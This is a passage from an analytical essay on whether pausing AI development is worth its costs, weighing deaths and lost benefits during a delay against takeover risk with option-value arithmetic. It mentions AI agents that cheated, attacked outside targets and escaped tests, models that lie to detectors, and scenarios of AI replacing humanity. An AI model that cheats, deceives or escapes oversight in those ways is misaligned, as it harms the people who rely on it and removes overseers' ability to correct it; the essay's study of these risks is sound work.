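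The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind leave out conflict. He discusses the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. In both, he argues, every feedback makes the danger worse, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is unrealistic because people respond to a technology according to what they believe about it. If depositors think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to disempower them may organise against it long before it does.

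Jedlička also borrows the historian of technology Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door. People decide whether to go through it, and they might later turn back, so the future may branch or reverse in ways that extrapolating present trends would miss.

This objection weakens the claim that the slide itself is irreversible more than the claim that people could not recover once it was complete. Strikes, elections and protests work because someone needs the strikers' labour, the voters' support or the soldiers' obedience. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear, so resistance would have to succeed before then. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the social processes that could shape the outcome, and he expects that even the approach of very powerful AI might cause major social upheaval. Conflict could stop a slow loss of influence, but it could also give power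 to whichever faction was most ready to use AI against the others.

Whether people react in time probably depends on how fast AI improves. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, contrasts two cases. If progress is gradual, people can see the danger from what existing systems do, without having to extrapolate. Ord thinks this could eventually allow the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. A laboratory one year behind the leader would also stay about one year behind. If recursive self-improvement sharply accelerates progress, the first laboratory to achieve it could gain a lead equivalent to many years of work, which would concentrate power before others had time to respond.

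Those who expect a series of small, correctable steps are therefore relying on having time to notice and correct mistakes. The speed-up that Amodei reports would leave less time for this, so anyone reassured by the small-steps objection has a reason to support pacing, which would keep the steps small.

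## Whether the costs of delay can be recovered

When supporters of delay call its costs recoverable, they may mean that the world can still reach a good future with advanced AI after waiting, or that it loses nothing by getting there late. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, just as a wedding guest who misses a train can take the next one to the town but may still miss the ceremony.

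A delay is recoverable at most in the sense that the world can still reach the same point later, and only if the delay ends. Suppose a woman's pension starts at 70 instead of 65 and she dies at 90. She receives the full monthly amount from the first payment, so her income recovers completely, but she has it for twenty years instead of twenty-five. Similarly, if AI would have made each year better from 2035 until some fixed date in the distant future, and a pause moves the start to 2040, the benefits of those five years are permanently lost.

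The first premise of the asymmetry is therefore false if it means that delay causes no permanent loss. That loss could still be small compared with what a failed transition would destroy.

### How much a delay has to achieve

How small the loss is depends on how long the good future would last. Suppose it would last *H* years if people reached it now, that each of those years is equally valuable, and that it ends on a fixed date. A failed transition then costs *H* good years, and a delay of *d* years costs *d* of them. Putting these into the earlier condition, (*p* − *p′*) × *L* > *C*, gives

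*p* − *p′* > *d*/*H*.

A delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of losing the good future by more than the fraction of that future it uses up. If the good future would last a thousand years, a ten-year delay uses up 1% of it, so it has to cut the risk by more than one percentage point. This slightly overstates the requirement, because a delay wastes no good years if the transition fails anyway. The exact threshold is (1 − *p′*) × *d*/*H*, where *p′* is the risk that remains after the delay, *d* is the length of the delay, and *H* is how long the good future would last without it.

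*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies this kind of reasoning to the whole accessible universe. It begins with an apparently overwhelming case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If the stars instead powered computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives per second.

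Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. He calculates that reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is consistent with the rule above, since *d*/*H* is 1% when *H* is 1 billion and *d* is 10 million.

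According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase from Bostrom's title to mean the loss if humanity went extinct, whereas Bostrom used it to mean the loss from delay. He argued that the loss from delay, though astronomical, is much smaller than the loss from extinction.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, mentions a loss from delay that no future technology could reverse. As the universe expands, entire galaxies move out of humanity's reach every year. The share lost is only about one part in five billion a year, so a ten-year delay would put about one part in 500 million out of reach, which is too small to be much of a reason to hurry.

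If the good future is shorter, a delay must reduce the risk by much more to be worthwhile. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom estimates that people could expect to live about 1,400 years if medicine kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. With *H* = 1,400, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 700,000 times the cut needed if the good future lasted a billion years.

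### Complications

The rule gives no value to the years people spend waiting, although they live through those years. If life now is half as good as it would be after a successful transition, a year of delay loses only half a good year, which roughly halves the threshold.

The assumption of a fixed end date is also questionable. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of human life over time as a curve, and a delay shifts the whole curve to the right. If something external ends the curve, such as the death of the sun, each year of delay replaces a year at the final level with one at today's level. But if humanity brings about its own end, for example by inventing a weapon it cannot survive, a delay may postpone the end too. People would then live through all the same years, plus an extra one at today's level for each year of delay. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing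 Progress* (2024) compares speeding everything up in such a world to skipping a good early track on an album. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears less music. A delay would be like playing an early track twice.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Both also assume that all kinds of progress move together, but a pause in AI would hold back one technology while others, including dangerous ones, continued to develop.

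Discounting can make delay look far worse. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a ten-year delay removes about 26% of the value of a good future, however long that future lasts. Discounting can also favour waiting, as it does in some cases in Bostrom's timing models. There is good reason to discount money, because people will probably be richer later and a given sum will then matter less to them. Ord argues that this reason does not apply to well-being itself. He also cites evidence that people care little about when a benefit reaches someone else, even if they are impatient for their own.

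The most awkward complication is that nobody knows *H*. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the good future would last 1,000 years and a 1% chance that it would last a billion. The average is about 10 million years, so a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the future were certain to last 1,000 years, the delay would have to cut the risk by one percentage point, which is 10,000 times as much. The result depends almost entirely on the unlikely case, so people who distrust conclusions that rest on a small chance of an enormous payoff have a reason to distrust this one.

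### Research, investment and income

Postponed research is probably the easiest ordinary cost of delay to recover. Ord observes that if one scientist does not make a discovery, someone else usually makes it later. Agriculture, for instance, began independently in at least five parts of the world. A delay will therefore seldom prevent a discovery permanently. There are exceptions when what researchers want to study is disappearing. If AI could help linguists record a language whose last three speakers are in their eighties, a ten-year delay might mean losing that language altogether.

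AI developers could make up some of their own lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while the computing power available to it keeps growing. It resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped, so it passes later milestones faster. Suppose that computing power doubles every year, that progress depends on the total amount a laboratory has used, and that the laboratory pauses for all of its second year. It will reach the level it would have had at the end of year three about four months late, and the level for the end of year five about one month late.

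The possibility that developers could recover lost time after a pause should worry supporters of delay as much as it reassures them. The later milestones are likely to be the dangerous ones, and if a year's pause postpones them by only a month, people gain only a month to prepare. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause extremely rapid progress once the agreement ended. In the paper's model, fast progress has one advantage, which is that the laboratory spends less time at each risky level. On one set of assumptions, a pause that taught nobody anything would still lower the risk if it began before about month 13, but would raise it if it began later. However, if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk. Governments could prevent the rush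 by also limiting chip production, but then developers would recover less of the lost time.

Investors could recover less than researchers could. After a three-year pause, a data centre's buildings and power lines would still be useful, but many of its chips would be out of date. The owners would lose less if they could keep using the chips to run existing models. Some companies that had borrowed heavily would go bankrupt, ruining their shareholders, but society would still have the buildings and equipment, which new owners could buy cheaply. Skilled teams would be harder to replace if their members had moved to other work.

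Even if growth later catches up, the people who lost income are often not the ones who benefit. A family that takes a child out of school because it cannot pay the fees gets nothing back when incomes are higher in 2060. Extra income also does less good when it reaches people who are already rich, so later growth is a poor substitute for money that poor people needed earlier. A single country could borrow abroad during a pause and repay the loan after the transition, but the whole world has nobody to borrow from. It could consume more during the pause only by investing less.

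### Deaths during a delay

According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 620 million in a decade, well below the nearly one billion that Barnett used, although the yearly number is rising. AI might not have saved all of these people. New treatments would also take time to develop after a successful transition, but this lag does not reduce the number of deaths that a delay causes. If cures would come fifteen years after the transition, a ten-year delay would make patients wait twenty-five years instead of fifteen, and those who died in between would have died because of the delay. A pause would cause fewer deaths if it stopped only the training of new frontier models and let doctors and drug companies keep using existing ones.

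The asymmetry holds for humanity, which can delay the transition and still complete it, but fails for the individuals who die during the delay. For example, a woman of 78 might die in the fourth year of a five-year pause. If humanity completes a safe transition two years later, and doctors can soon afterwards cure the disease that killed her, the pause will have had the same result for her own life as a failed transition.

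Some supporters of delay deny that a government harms patients by slowing down a cure, because the disease kills them. Barnett replies that most people would say a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating had harmed the patient. The deaths are equally irreversible whoever is to blame, but the dispute matters for blame, and perhaps a government should need a stronger justification for killing people than for failing to save them.

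### Whose future counts

On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, deaths during a delay and deaths in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss and can be compared by number. About 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If everyone who dies loses an equally long life, a one-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to offset the deaths during it, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5 points. Barnett's verdicts on his one-year and ten-year delays both fit these figures. One of his critics conceded that a pause would fail this test if it cut the risk by less than about a point a year and future lives counted for nothing, but expected a real pause to achieve more.

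With *H* = 1,400, the simple rule gave a threshold of only 0.7 points for the same ten years. It assumed that the good life would end on a fixed date, so that everyone would lose ten years of it. But someone who survives the delay can still expect 1,400 years from the day the medicine arrives. Survivors therefore lose very little, while people who die before that day lose all of those years.

Most of the people who die during a delay are old, so how much is lost depends heavily on what AI medicine could do for them. If it could restore their youth, they would lose as much by dying as anyone else. If it could give them only twenty more years, while extinction would take sixty from the average person, a year of delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by only a quarter of a percentage point to make up for the deaths. A delay may also be in a young person's own interest but strongly against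 an old person's. A typical American man of 25 has about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45, whereas an 80-year-old will more likely than not die within ten years.

On an impersonal view, the people who die during a delay still matter, but so does everyone who may live later. There could be so many future people that a tiny increase in their chance of existing outweighs hundreds of millions of deaths. Ord calculates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, bringing progress forward by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. The table gives the thresholds for a ten-year delay.

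| Whose future counts | Reduction in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Humanity's, if it lasts a billion years | 0.000001 |
| Humanity's, if it lasts a million years | 0.001 |
| A fixed span of 1,400 years, ignoring deaths during the delay | 0.7 |
| That of people alive now, including deaths during the delay | about 7.5 |

Bostrom had already described this division in 2003. He wrote that if nobody then alive would live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people. On a person-affecting view, this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty or disease, and preventing it would not automatically come first. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of those people would live long enough to share in an enormously better future, which gave them a reason to want both safety and speed. Where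 the two conflict, he argued, someone who counts everyone's well-being should always choose safety, while someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

His version of the person-affecting view also included people who will exist in the future, but he argued that this makes little practical difference. Any large decision changes who meets whom and which children they have. Different people would exist without a pause, so pausing would make hardly any particular future person better or worse off.

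Barnett finds the impersonal view "ghastly" because it counts so many possible people that everyone now alive barely matters by comparison. But a strict person-affecting view also has consequences that are hard to accept. It implies that if everyone alive today enjoyed 1,400 happy years and humanity then died out, nothing would have gone wrong unless those people minded.

### Is the case for delay really utilitarian?

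Barnett also objects that the usual case for delay does not follow even from the impersonal view. He describes that case as Bostrom's astronomical waste argument combined with the claim that delay would make AI safer. Bostrom's argument clearly applies to an asteroid that would destroy all complex life, and with it any chance of a future civilisation. It applies less clearly if AI systems would build a civilisation after replacing humanity, as Barnett expects, because an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to value human happiness above that of equally sentient machines.

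Barnett therefore suspects that supporters of delay are really attached to the human species itself. He compares an AI takeover to ordinary generational change, in which everyone alive also dies and is replaced. If supporters are instead concerned for people alive today, he thinks the prospect of faster medical progress should make them favour acceleration unless the risk is high. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considered three moral perspectives and found that a significant delay for alignment was clearly beneficial from only one of them, which was not total utilitarianism. He accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, for instance by showing that the AI systems would not be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering, but he complains that supporters rarely do.

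Critics reply that children inherit many of their parents' values through genes and upbringing, while misaligned AI would not. Some also point out that many people who worry about AI would happily leave the future to digital copies of human minds, so they cannot be trying to preserve a biological species. Barnett answers that such copies are still human in a broader sense, and that an impartial utilitarian would give their humanity no weight. He seems to be right about that, but his critics don't have to be impartial utilitarians. They can want human projects, relationships and traditions to continue without believing that machine happiness is worth less.

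Another reply rests only on what people alive now want. Many of them want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and extinction would frustrate that wish. Barnett doubts that the wish is very strong, because people save little money for distant generations. But one family's savings have practically no effect on whether humanity survives, so even people who care deeply about its survival have little reason to save for it.

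The arithmetic also favours Barnett less than it first appears. If a future run by AI has a fraction *f* of the value of a good human one, the loss from a takeover is (1 − *f*) × *L*, and the threshold becomes *d*/(*H* × (1 − *f*)). If *f* is 90% and *H* is a billion years, a ten-year delay still has to cut the risk by only 0.00001 percentage points. The two futures would have to be equal in value to within one part in a million for the threshold to reach one percentage point.

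Barnett can reply that *f* might be greater than 1. If AI systems would create more value than humans, a delay that kept humans in control would make the long-term future worse. The stakes are so large that someone who simply maximises expected value could favour delay even if the chance that AI would do worse were 51% and the chance that it would do better were 49%. Barnett considers such a small difference too fragile to act on. He would suspend judgement about the distant future and decide by the effects on people alive today, which are easier to estimate. Some of his critics see the same ignorance as a reason to delay until researchers have found out what goals AI systems acquire.

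## Option value and what waiting must teach

Barnett's critics would wait until researchers know more about the goals that AI systems acquire. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much people would learn and what they could still do in response. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first about developing wild land and later about building factories. They use the term "quasi-option value" for the part of option value that comes from being able to use information that arrives while one waits.

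### Forests and factories

Suppose a government can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but nobody has screened the forest's species for useful genes. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the farmland's value with the forest's expected value and recommends clearing if the farmland is worth more. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this comparison undervalues preservation. It ignores the government's option to preserve the forest now and decide again next year, when it may know more, an option it loses by clearing the forest. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and called this advantage of the flexible choice the "irreversibility effect".

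The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that is worth preserving only if its genes turn out to be valuable. Preserving it is worth 320 if they are and 60 if they are not, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. A government that waits to find out will preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, getting 140 instead of 60.

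Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the gain from waiting by comparing two planners. One replaces every uncertain benefit with its average and picks the best option. The other waits to learn the actual benefits before choosing. Ignoring any losses from the delay, the second planner does at least as well on average, and does better whenever the facts could change the choice. Fisher admits that he, like many other analysts, has used the first method.

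Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Siddiqui's *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* (2011) gives the example of a widget factory that costs 1,600 to build and then makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773 on average, even though the firm loses a year's sales.

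The factory is profitable on average, so a firm following the usual rule would build it. But building ends the firm's opportunity to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck count that lost opportunity as part of the cost of investing. This added cost can be large. In simulations with reasonable assumptions, McDonald and Siegel found that it may be best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost.

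### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the launch of a very powerful AI system. Suppose success would be worth 100, an irreversible disaster −100, and not launching 0. A launch has a 20% chance of disaster. The developers can launch now or wait a year. Waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 5, whether or not they then launch.

Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Suppose researchers would find out for certain during the year whether the system was safe. The developers would launch it if it was and cancel it if it wasn't, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 5 = 75. If the researchers learned nothing, the developers would launch a year later, and waiting would be worth 60 − 5 = 55.

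The quasi-option value is how much learning is worth to someone who waits, which is 75 − 55 = 20. It also equals the average loss the warning prevents, since the warning avoids a loss of 100 in 20% of cases. It does not include the effect of the delay itself. If waiting the year reduced the payoff by 50 instead of 5, the quasi-option value would still be 20, but waiting would be a mistake.

Dixit and Pindyck instead measure how much better off someone is for being allowed to wait. Here that is 75 − 60 = 15, or the 20 gained from learning minus the 5 lost by waiting. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, credits Mensink and Requate with showing that they differ, and works out the general relation between them. Fisher's derivation holds if the decision-maker would wait even with nothing to learn, but in this example someone who expected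 to learn nothing would launch at once. Terminology also varies, and under the OECD's definition the quasi-option value here would be 15.

The 75 already includes the benefit of learning, so anyone who has compared it with the 60 should not count option value as another reason to wait.

The value of success doesn't affect the choice between launching now and waiting a year for a perfect warning, because the developers get it either way. The choice depends only on whether the disaster they avoid outweighs what they lose by waiting. Siddiqui describes a similar result for factories, the "bad news principle", which goes back to a 1983 paper by Bernanke. When a firm should invest depends on how far the price might fall, but not on how far it might rise. The enormous benefits people hope for from AI therefore count against waiting only by increasing what is lost in each year of delay.

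### Caution and safety progress

The irreversibility effect differs from ordinary caution because it does not require risk aversion. The example assumes none, since it weighs each outcome only by its probability, and Fisher stresses that the same is true of the original model. An older economic concept, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion and, unlike quasi-option value, can be negative.

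Caution alone is not a reason to wait. Suppose very cautious developers count the disaster as −500. Launching is then worth −20, so they would rather not launch. If a year's wait would teach them nothing and make nothing safer, they should cancel the project today rather than lose 5 by waiting a year to cancel it.

Safety progress during the wait is a separate benefit. Suppose researchers could not find out whether this system was safe, but could improve their methods enough to halve the risk to 10%. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 75, the same as with the perfect warning, even though the quasi-option value is now zero.

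One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the developers had to commit today to launching in a year, with no way to cancel. Safety progress would be worth as much as before, but a warning would be worthless because nobody could act on it.

In practice, learning which systems are dangerous and making them safer often go together, since a researcher who finds a fault may also learn how to repair it. If the developers could repair every faulty system at no extra cost, waiting would be worth 95. The third premise of the asymmetry, that waiting lowers the risk or teaches something useful, covers both benefits. Someone who doubts that a pause would reveal which systems are dangerous can still believe that it would make them safer.

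### Imperfect warnings

No real test would catch every dangerous system. If warnings catch a share *s* of the bad cases and there are no false alarms, waiting is worth 55 + 20*s*. This is more than 60 only if *s* is above 25%.

The lower the risk, the better the warnings have to be. For a chance of disaster *p* of no more than 50%, the share of bad cases that the warnings catch, *s*, must exceed 5/(100*p*). At a 10% chance of disaster, the warnings must catch more than half of the bad cases, and at 50%, more than a tenth. At 5% or below, even a perfect warning would not justify waiting the year.

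Passing an imperfect test gives only limited reassurance. If the test catches half of the bad cases, a system that passes still has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, has a similar view of his field's tools. He says interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but failing to do so "tells us little" (quoted by the blogger James Henry in *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

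False alarms make waiting less valuable. Suppose the test catches half of the bad systems but also flags one good system in ten, and the developers permanently abandon every system it flags. Waiting is then worth 72 − 10 − 5 = 57, which is less than launching now. In this example, good systems are four times as common as bad ones, so each percentage point of false alarms cancels the benefit of four points of detection. The loss would be smaller if an alarm led to further study instead of abandonment.

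Nobody knows what *s* would be for AI, and economists have seldom measured quasi-option value even for forests and lakes. The OECD describes two studies with very different results. Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They could have the improvement now, or put off the decision for a year and learn more about its value. The compensation they implicitly wanted for deciding now was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay for the improvement.

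### What irreversibility contributes

If the developers could reverse a disaster, with a total loss of 10 instead of 100, launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. Waiting for a perfect warning would still be worth only 75, because it would prevent an average loss of 2 but sacrifice 5. The developers would do better to launch the system and find out that way whether it was safe.

| Choice | Value |
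|---|---|
| Wait and learn nothing | 55 |
| Launch now | 60 |
| Wait for warnings that catch half of the bad cases | 65 |
| Wait for a perfect warning | 75 |
| Launch now, if a disaster is reversible at a total loss of 10 | 78 |

The disaster has also become less severe, and a permanent loss of 10 would give the same result. Reversibility matters here because it limits a loss that would otherwise reach 100. If the total loss, including any loss from the reversal itself, were more than 25, it would again be better to wait for the perfect warning.

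The reversal also has to work. Suppose the developers can reverse a share *r* of disasters and lose the full 100 in the rest. Launching now is then worth 60 + 18*r*, so it beats waiting for a perfect warning only if *r* is above 83%. If warnings catch only half of the bad cases, the developers could still reverse some of the disasters that the warnings miss. Waiting is then worth 65 + 9*r*, so launching now is better if *r* is above about 56%. People who expect society to correct AI's mistakes as they appear, as it did with lifts and anaesthesia, therefore have a reasonable case for launching now if warnings would be poor, but they need much more confidence in correction if warnings would be good.

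### When information can help

Waiting has quasi-option value only if information arrives before anyone has to commit and the decision-maker can act on it. Fisher points out that the option to postpone a project is valuable because of what people learn in the meantime, which is itself valuable because they have not yet gone ahead.

The probabilities of meeting these requirements multiply. Suppose 80% of dangerous systems would show researchers some sign of trouble, 60% of those signs would appear before launch, and developers would heed half of the signs that came in time. Warnings would then prevent 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of disasters, just short of the 25% needed to justify the wait, even though each requirement is met at least half the time.

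Developers may be unable or unwilling to act on what they learn. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will withhold it, voluntarily or because rules require it, once they see signs of trouble. A company that has spent billions on a model has a strong motive to explain a warning away. Competition can also discourage developers from acting on warnings, and Siddiqui notes that waiting may be worth less to a firm if others threaten to enter the market. If a rival is going to launch an equally dangerous system next year, one laboratory's discovery of the danger won't protect anyone unless the rival believes it too. Waiting is also worth less if the pause might never end, because developers must be free to launch after good news.

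### When better information favours the bolder choice

Expecting to know more later seems to be a reason to keep more options open now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it is when the choice is all or nothing. Better information makes holding back more valuable and does not change the value of committing, so anyone who would hold back when expecting little information would also hold back when expecting more.

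But many choices are a matter of degree, and for these the effect can go either way. In one of Epstein's models, a planner can pave over as much farmland as she likes but cannot turn a road back into a field. As one would expect, she should pave less now if better information is coming.

In another model, a man divides his wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn more about investment returns later. Spending is the irreversible choice, because he cannot get back what he spends. Better information is a reason to save more, because he will be able to use his savings more wisely. But it also improves his prospects, so he can afford to spend more today, just as a hiker in the desert who will receive a map of the wells tomorrow can safely drink more of her water today. In Epstein's model, he saves more if his relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra money loses its value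 to him, is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the expected result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one time to another.

Launching a system that could take permanent control is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's proof supports waiting if there is something to learn. But the speed of AI development is a matter of degree. A company that expects much better monitoring tools next year might go slower now, so that it has fewer risky systems in use when it finds out which ones are dangerous. It might also go faster, expecting the tools to catch its mistakes. Going faster is reasonable only if those mistakes can still be corrected when the tools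 arrive.

### What extra time could teach about AI

In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because people would have had little use for the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or hacking. He compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't.

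In terms of the example, Amodei claims that *s* was too low in 2023 and is high enough now. If studying the models of 2023 would have exposed 5% of bad cases, waiting was worth 56, which is less than launching. If studying current models would expose half of them, waiting is worth 65. Amodei also expects researchers to use the time to improve alignment, and he wants the public to have time to deliberate. Both could be valuable even if no warning ever led a company to cancel a launch.

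If the models of 2023 were like bacteria, as his comparison suggests, people in 2029 may think the same of the models of 2026, and there will always be a reason to postpone slowing down until there are better models to study. The best answer to this objection is that current agents have already cheated, attacked outside targets and escaped from tests, so researchers can now study some of the behaviour they fear in systems they can still stop. However, they cannot learn directly from these systems whether a far more capable one would succeed in hiding the same behaviour.

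If governments and companies will tolerate only one pause, they may do better to save it until AI can speed up safety research. But a first pause could make later ones easier by creating inspection systems and a precedent, or harder if people concluded that nothing useful had come of it.

Lifland, who wants a delay of many years, doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work as the companies hope.

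In the example, a long wait is hard to justify. If each year of delay reduces value by 5, four years reduce it by 20, which is the most a perfect warning could save. Someone who favors a ten-year wait has to think that the disaster would be much worse than −100, that a year of delay reduces value by much less than 5, or that the risk is well above 20%. The first is easy to accept on an impersonal view, because extinction would also prevent so many future lives.

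In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, writes that he does not expect several fundamental debates about AI to be settled until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, as a rough way of saying that these debates remain open. He wants a pause now, despite the uncertainty.

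Information would be worth most in the example at odds of 50%, where launching now would be worth 0 and waiting for a perfect warning would be worth 45. But if the answers come only after the launch, their quasi-option value is zero, however important they are. Irving's pessimism therefore supports a pause only on certain assumptions, such as that researchers could find the answers before the launch if a pause gave them enough time. If only the dangerous systems could provide the answers, a pause would not help find them, and its supporters would have to rely on safety progress or argue that nobody should launch at such odds.

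### Learning by building

Some critics of pausing agree that people need to know more, but argue that the only way to learn it is to build stronger systems. Aviation offers some support for this view. Engineers learned much of what they know about how repeated pressurisation weakens an aircraft's cabin only after Comet jet airliners broke up in flight in the 1950s, and they could not have learned it from unpressurised aircraft such as gliders.

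Investment theory allows for this. Siddiqui notes that if a firm can learn what a project will cost only by working on it, the firm may do better to start the first phase to get that information. Waiting would then have a cost, and the firm would learn nothing from it, as in the case worth 55.

Suppose that a pause with no new systems would teach nothing, but that the developers could build a weaker system and study it for a year. The study would let them catch 80% of bad cases in the final system, so the position after it would be worth 55 + 20 × 0.8 = 71. Suppose also that the weaker system has a 2% chance of causing the disaster. The whole plan is then worth 0.98 × 71 − 0.02 × 100, or about 67.6. This is better than launching the final system now and much better than waiting without building anything. The plan remains better than launching now as long as the weaker system's chance of causing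 the disaster is below about 6.4%.

The wish to learn before committing can therefore be a reason to build, but only to build systems that are unlikely to do permanent harm. The Comet crashes killed the people on board, but later passengers benefited from what engineers learned. If an AI system took permanent control of the world, nobody could use the lesson.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses a comparable choice for companies adopting AI, which can deploy a system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. In the model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both piloting and waiting more attractive but does not change the value of full deployment. Faster expected progress can even be a reason to delay full deployment, because a company tied to this year's system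 may gain little from next year's improvements.

The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because a company that abandons a pilot loses only what it spent, while a test of an AI system can do wider harm. The attack on Hugging Face began with an internal test that was supposed to be contained. Tewari also leaves out competition. In the example, suppose there were a 50% chance that rivals would force the developers to launch the final system, whatever they had learned from the weaker one. The plan would then be worth slightly less than 60, and building the weaker system first would have gained the developers nothing.

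Tewari also points out that the advice to start small is incomplete unless what people learn on a small scale carries over to the full-sized system. This applies directly to AI safety, where a method that detects lies in a model that lies badly may fail on one that lies well.

### Small steps

Amodei's waiting period can combine learning by building with flexibility, because people can study a more capable model after a company trains it and before it helps to build the next one. If a year's wait means a loss of 5, a 14-day wait means a loss of about 0.2, and in the example catching just 1% of bad cases would make up for it. Häggström's complaint that 14 days is far too short is compatible with this, since a precaution can be well worth taking and still leave nearly all of the danger in place.

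Dividing development into steps does not make it safe by itself. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one will is about 18%, nearly as high as the 20% risk of launching at once. To do much better, people have to learn enough from the early steps to make the later ones safer, or to stop. They also need time to study each system before they build the next. How much time is worth taking depends on how quickly testing reduces the risk, which Bostrom models explicitly.

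## Models of how long to wait

Delaying the launch of superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safer, but it also exposes people for longer to existing dangers, such as nuclear war and cancer. These dangers are a background risk, which accumulates over time, while the launch is a transition risk, which humanity runs once. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) states that a delay reduces the total risk as long as each extra year lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds to the other risks.

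McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add only about 0.0001 points a year. If they were the only other danger, humanity should wait the full fifty years it would take to bring the risk from AI to zero. Human-made dangers such as nuclear war are much larger, and for any one person the chance of dying of disease or old age is larger still. The best time to wait therefore depends heavily on which of these dangers a model includes.

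### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette, which he finds misleading because people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something else. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation could kill him at once, but it could also give him many healthy years. A better surgeon may become available later, if he lives that long.

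The surgery analogy suits a person-affecting view better than an impersonal one. Other people live on when a patient dies in surgery, but a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent future generations from existing. A company that launches superintelligence also makes that decision for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides only for himself.

Bostrom first asks whether launching immediately would be better than never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

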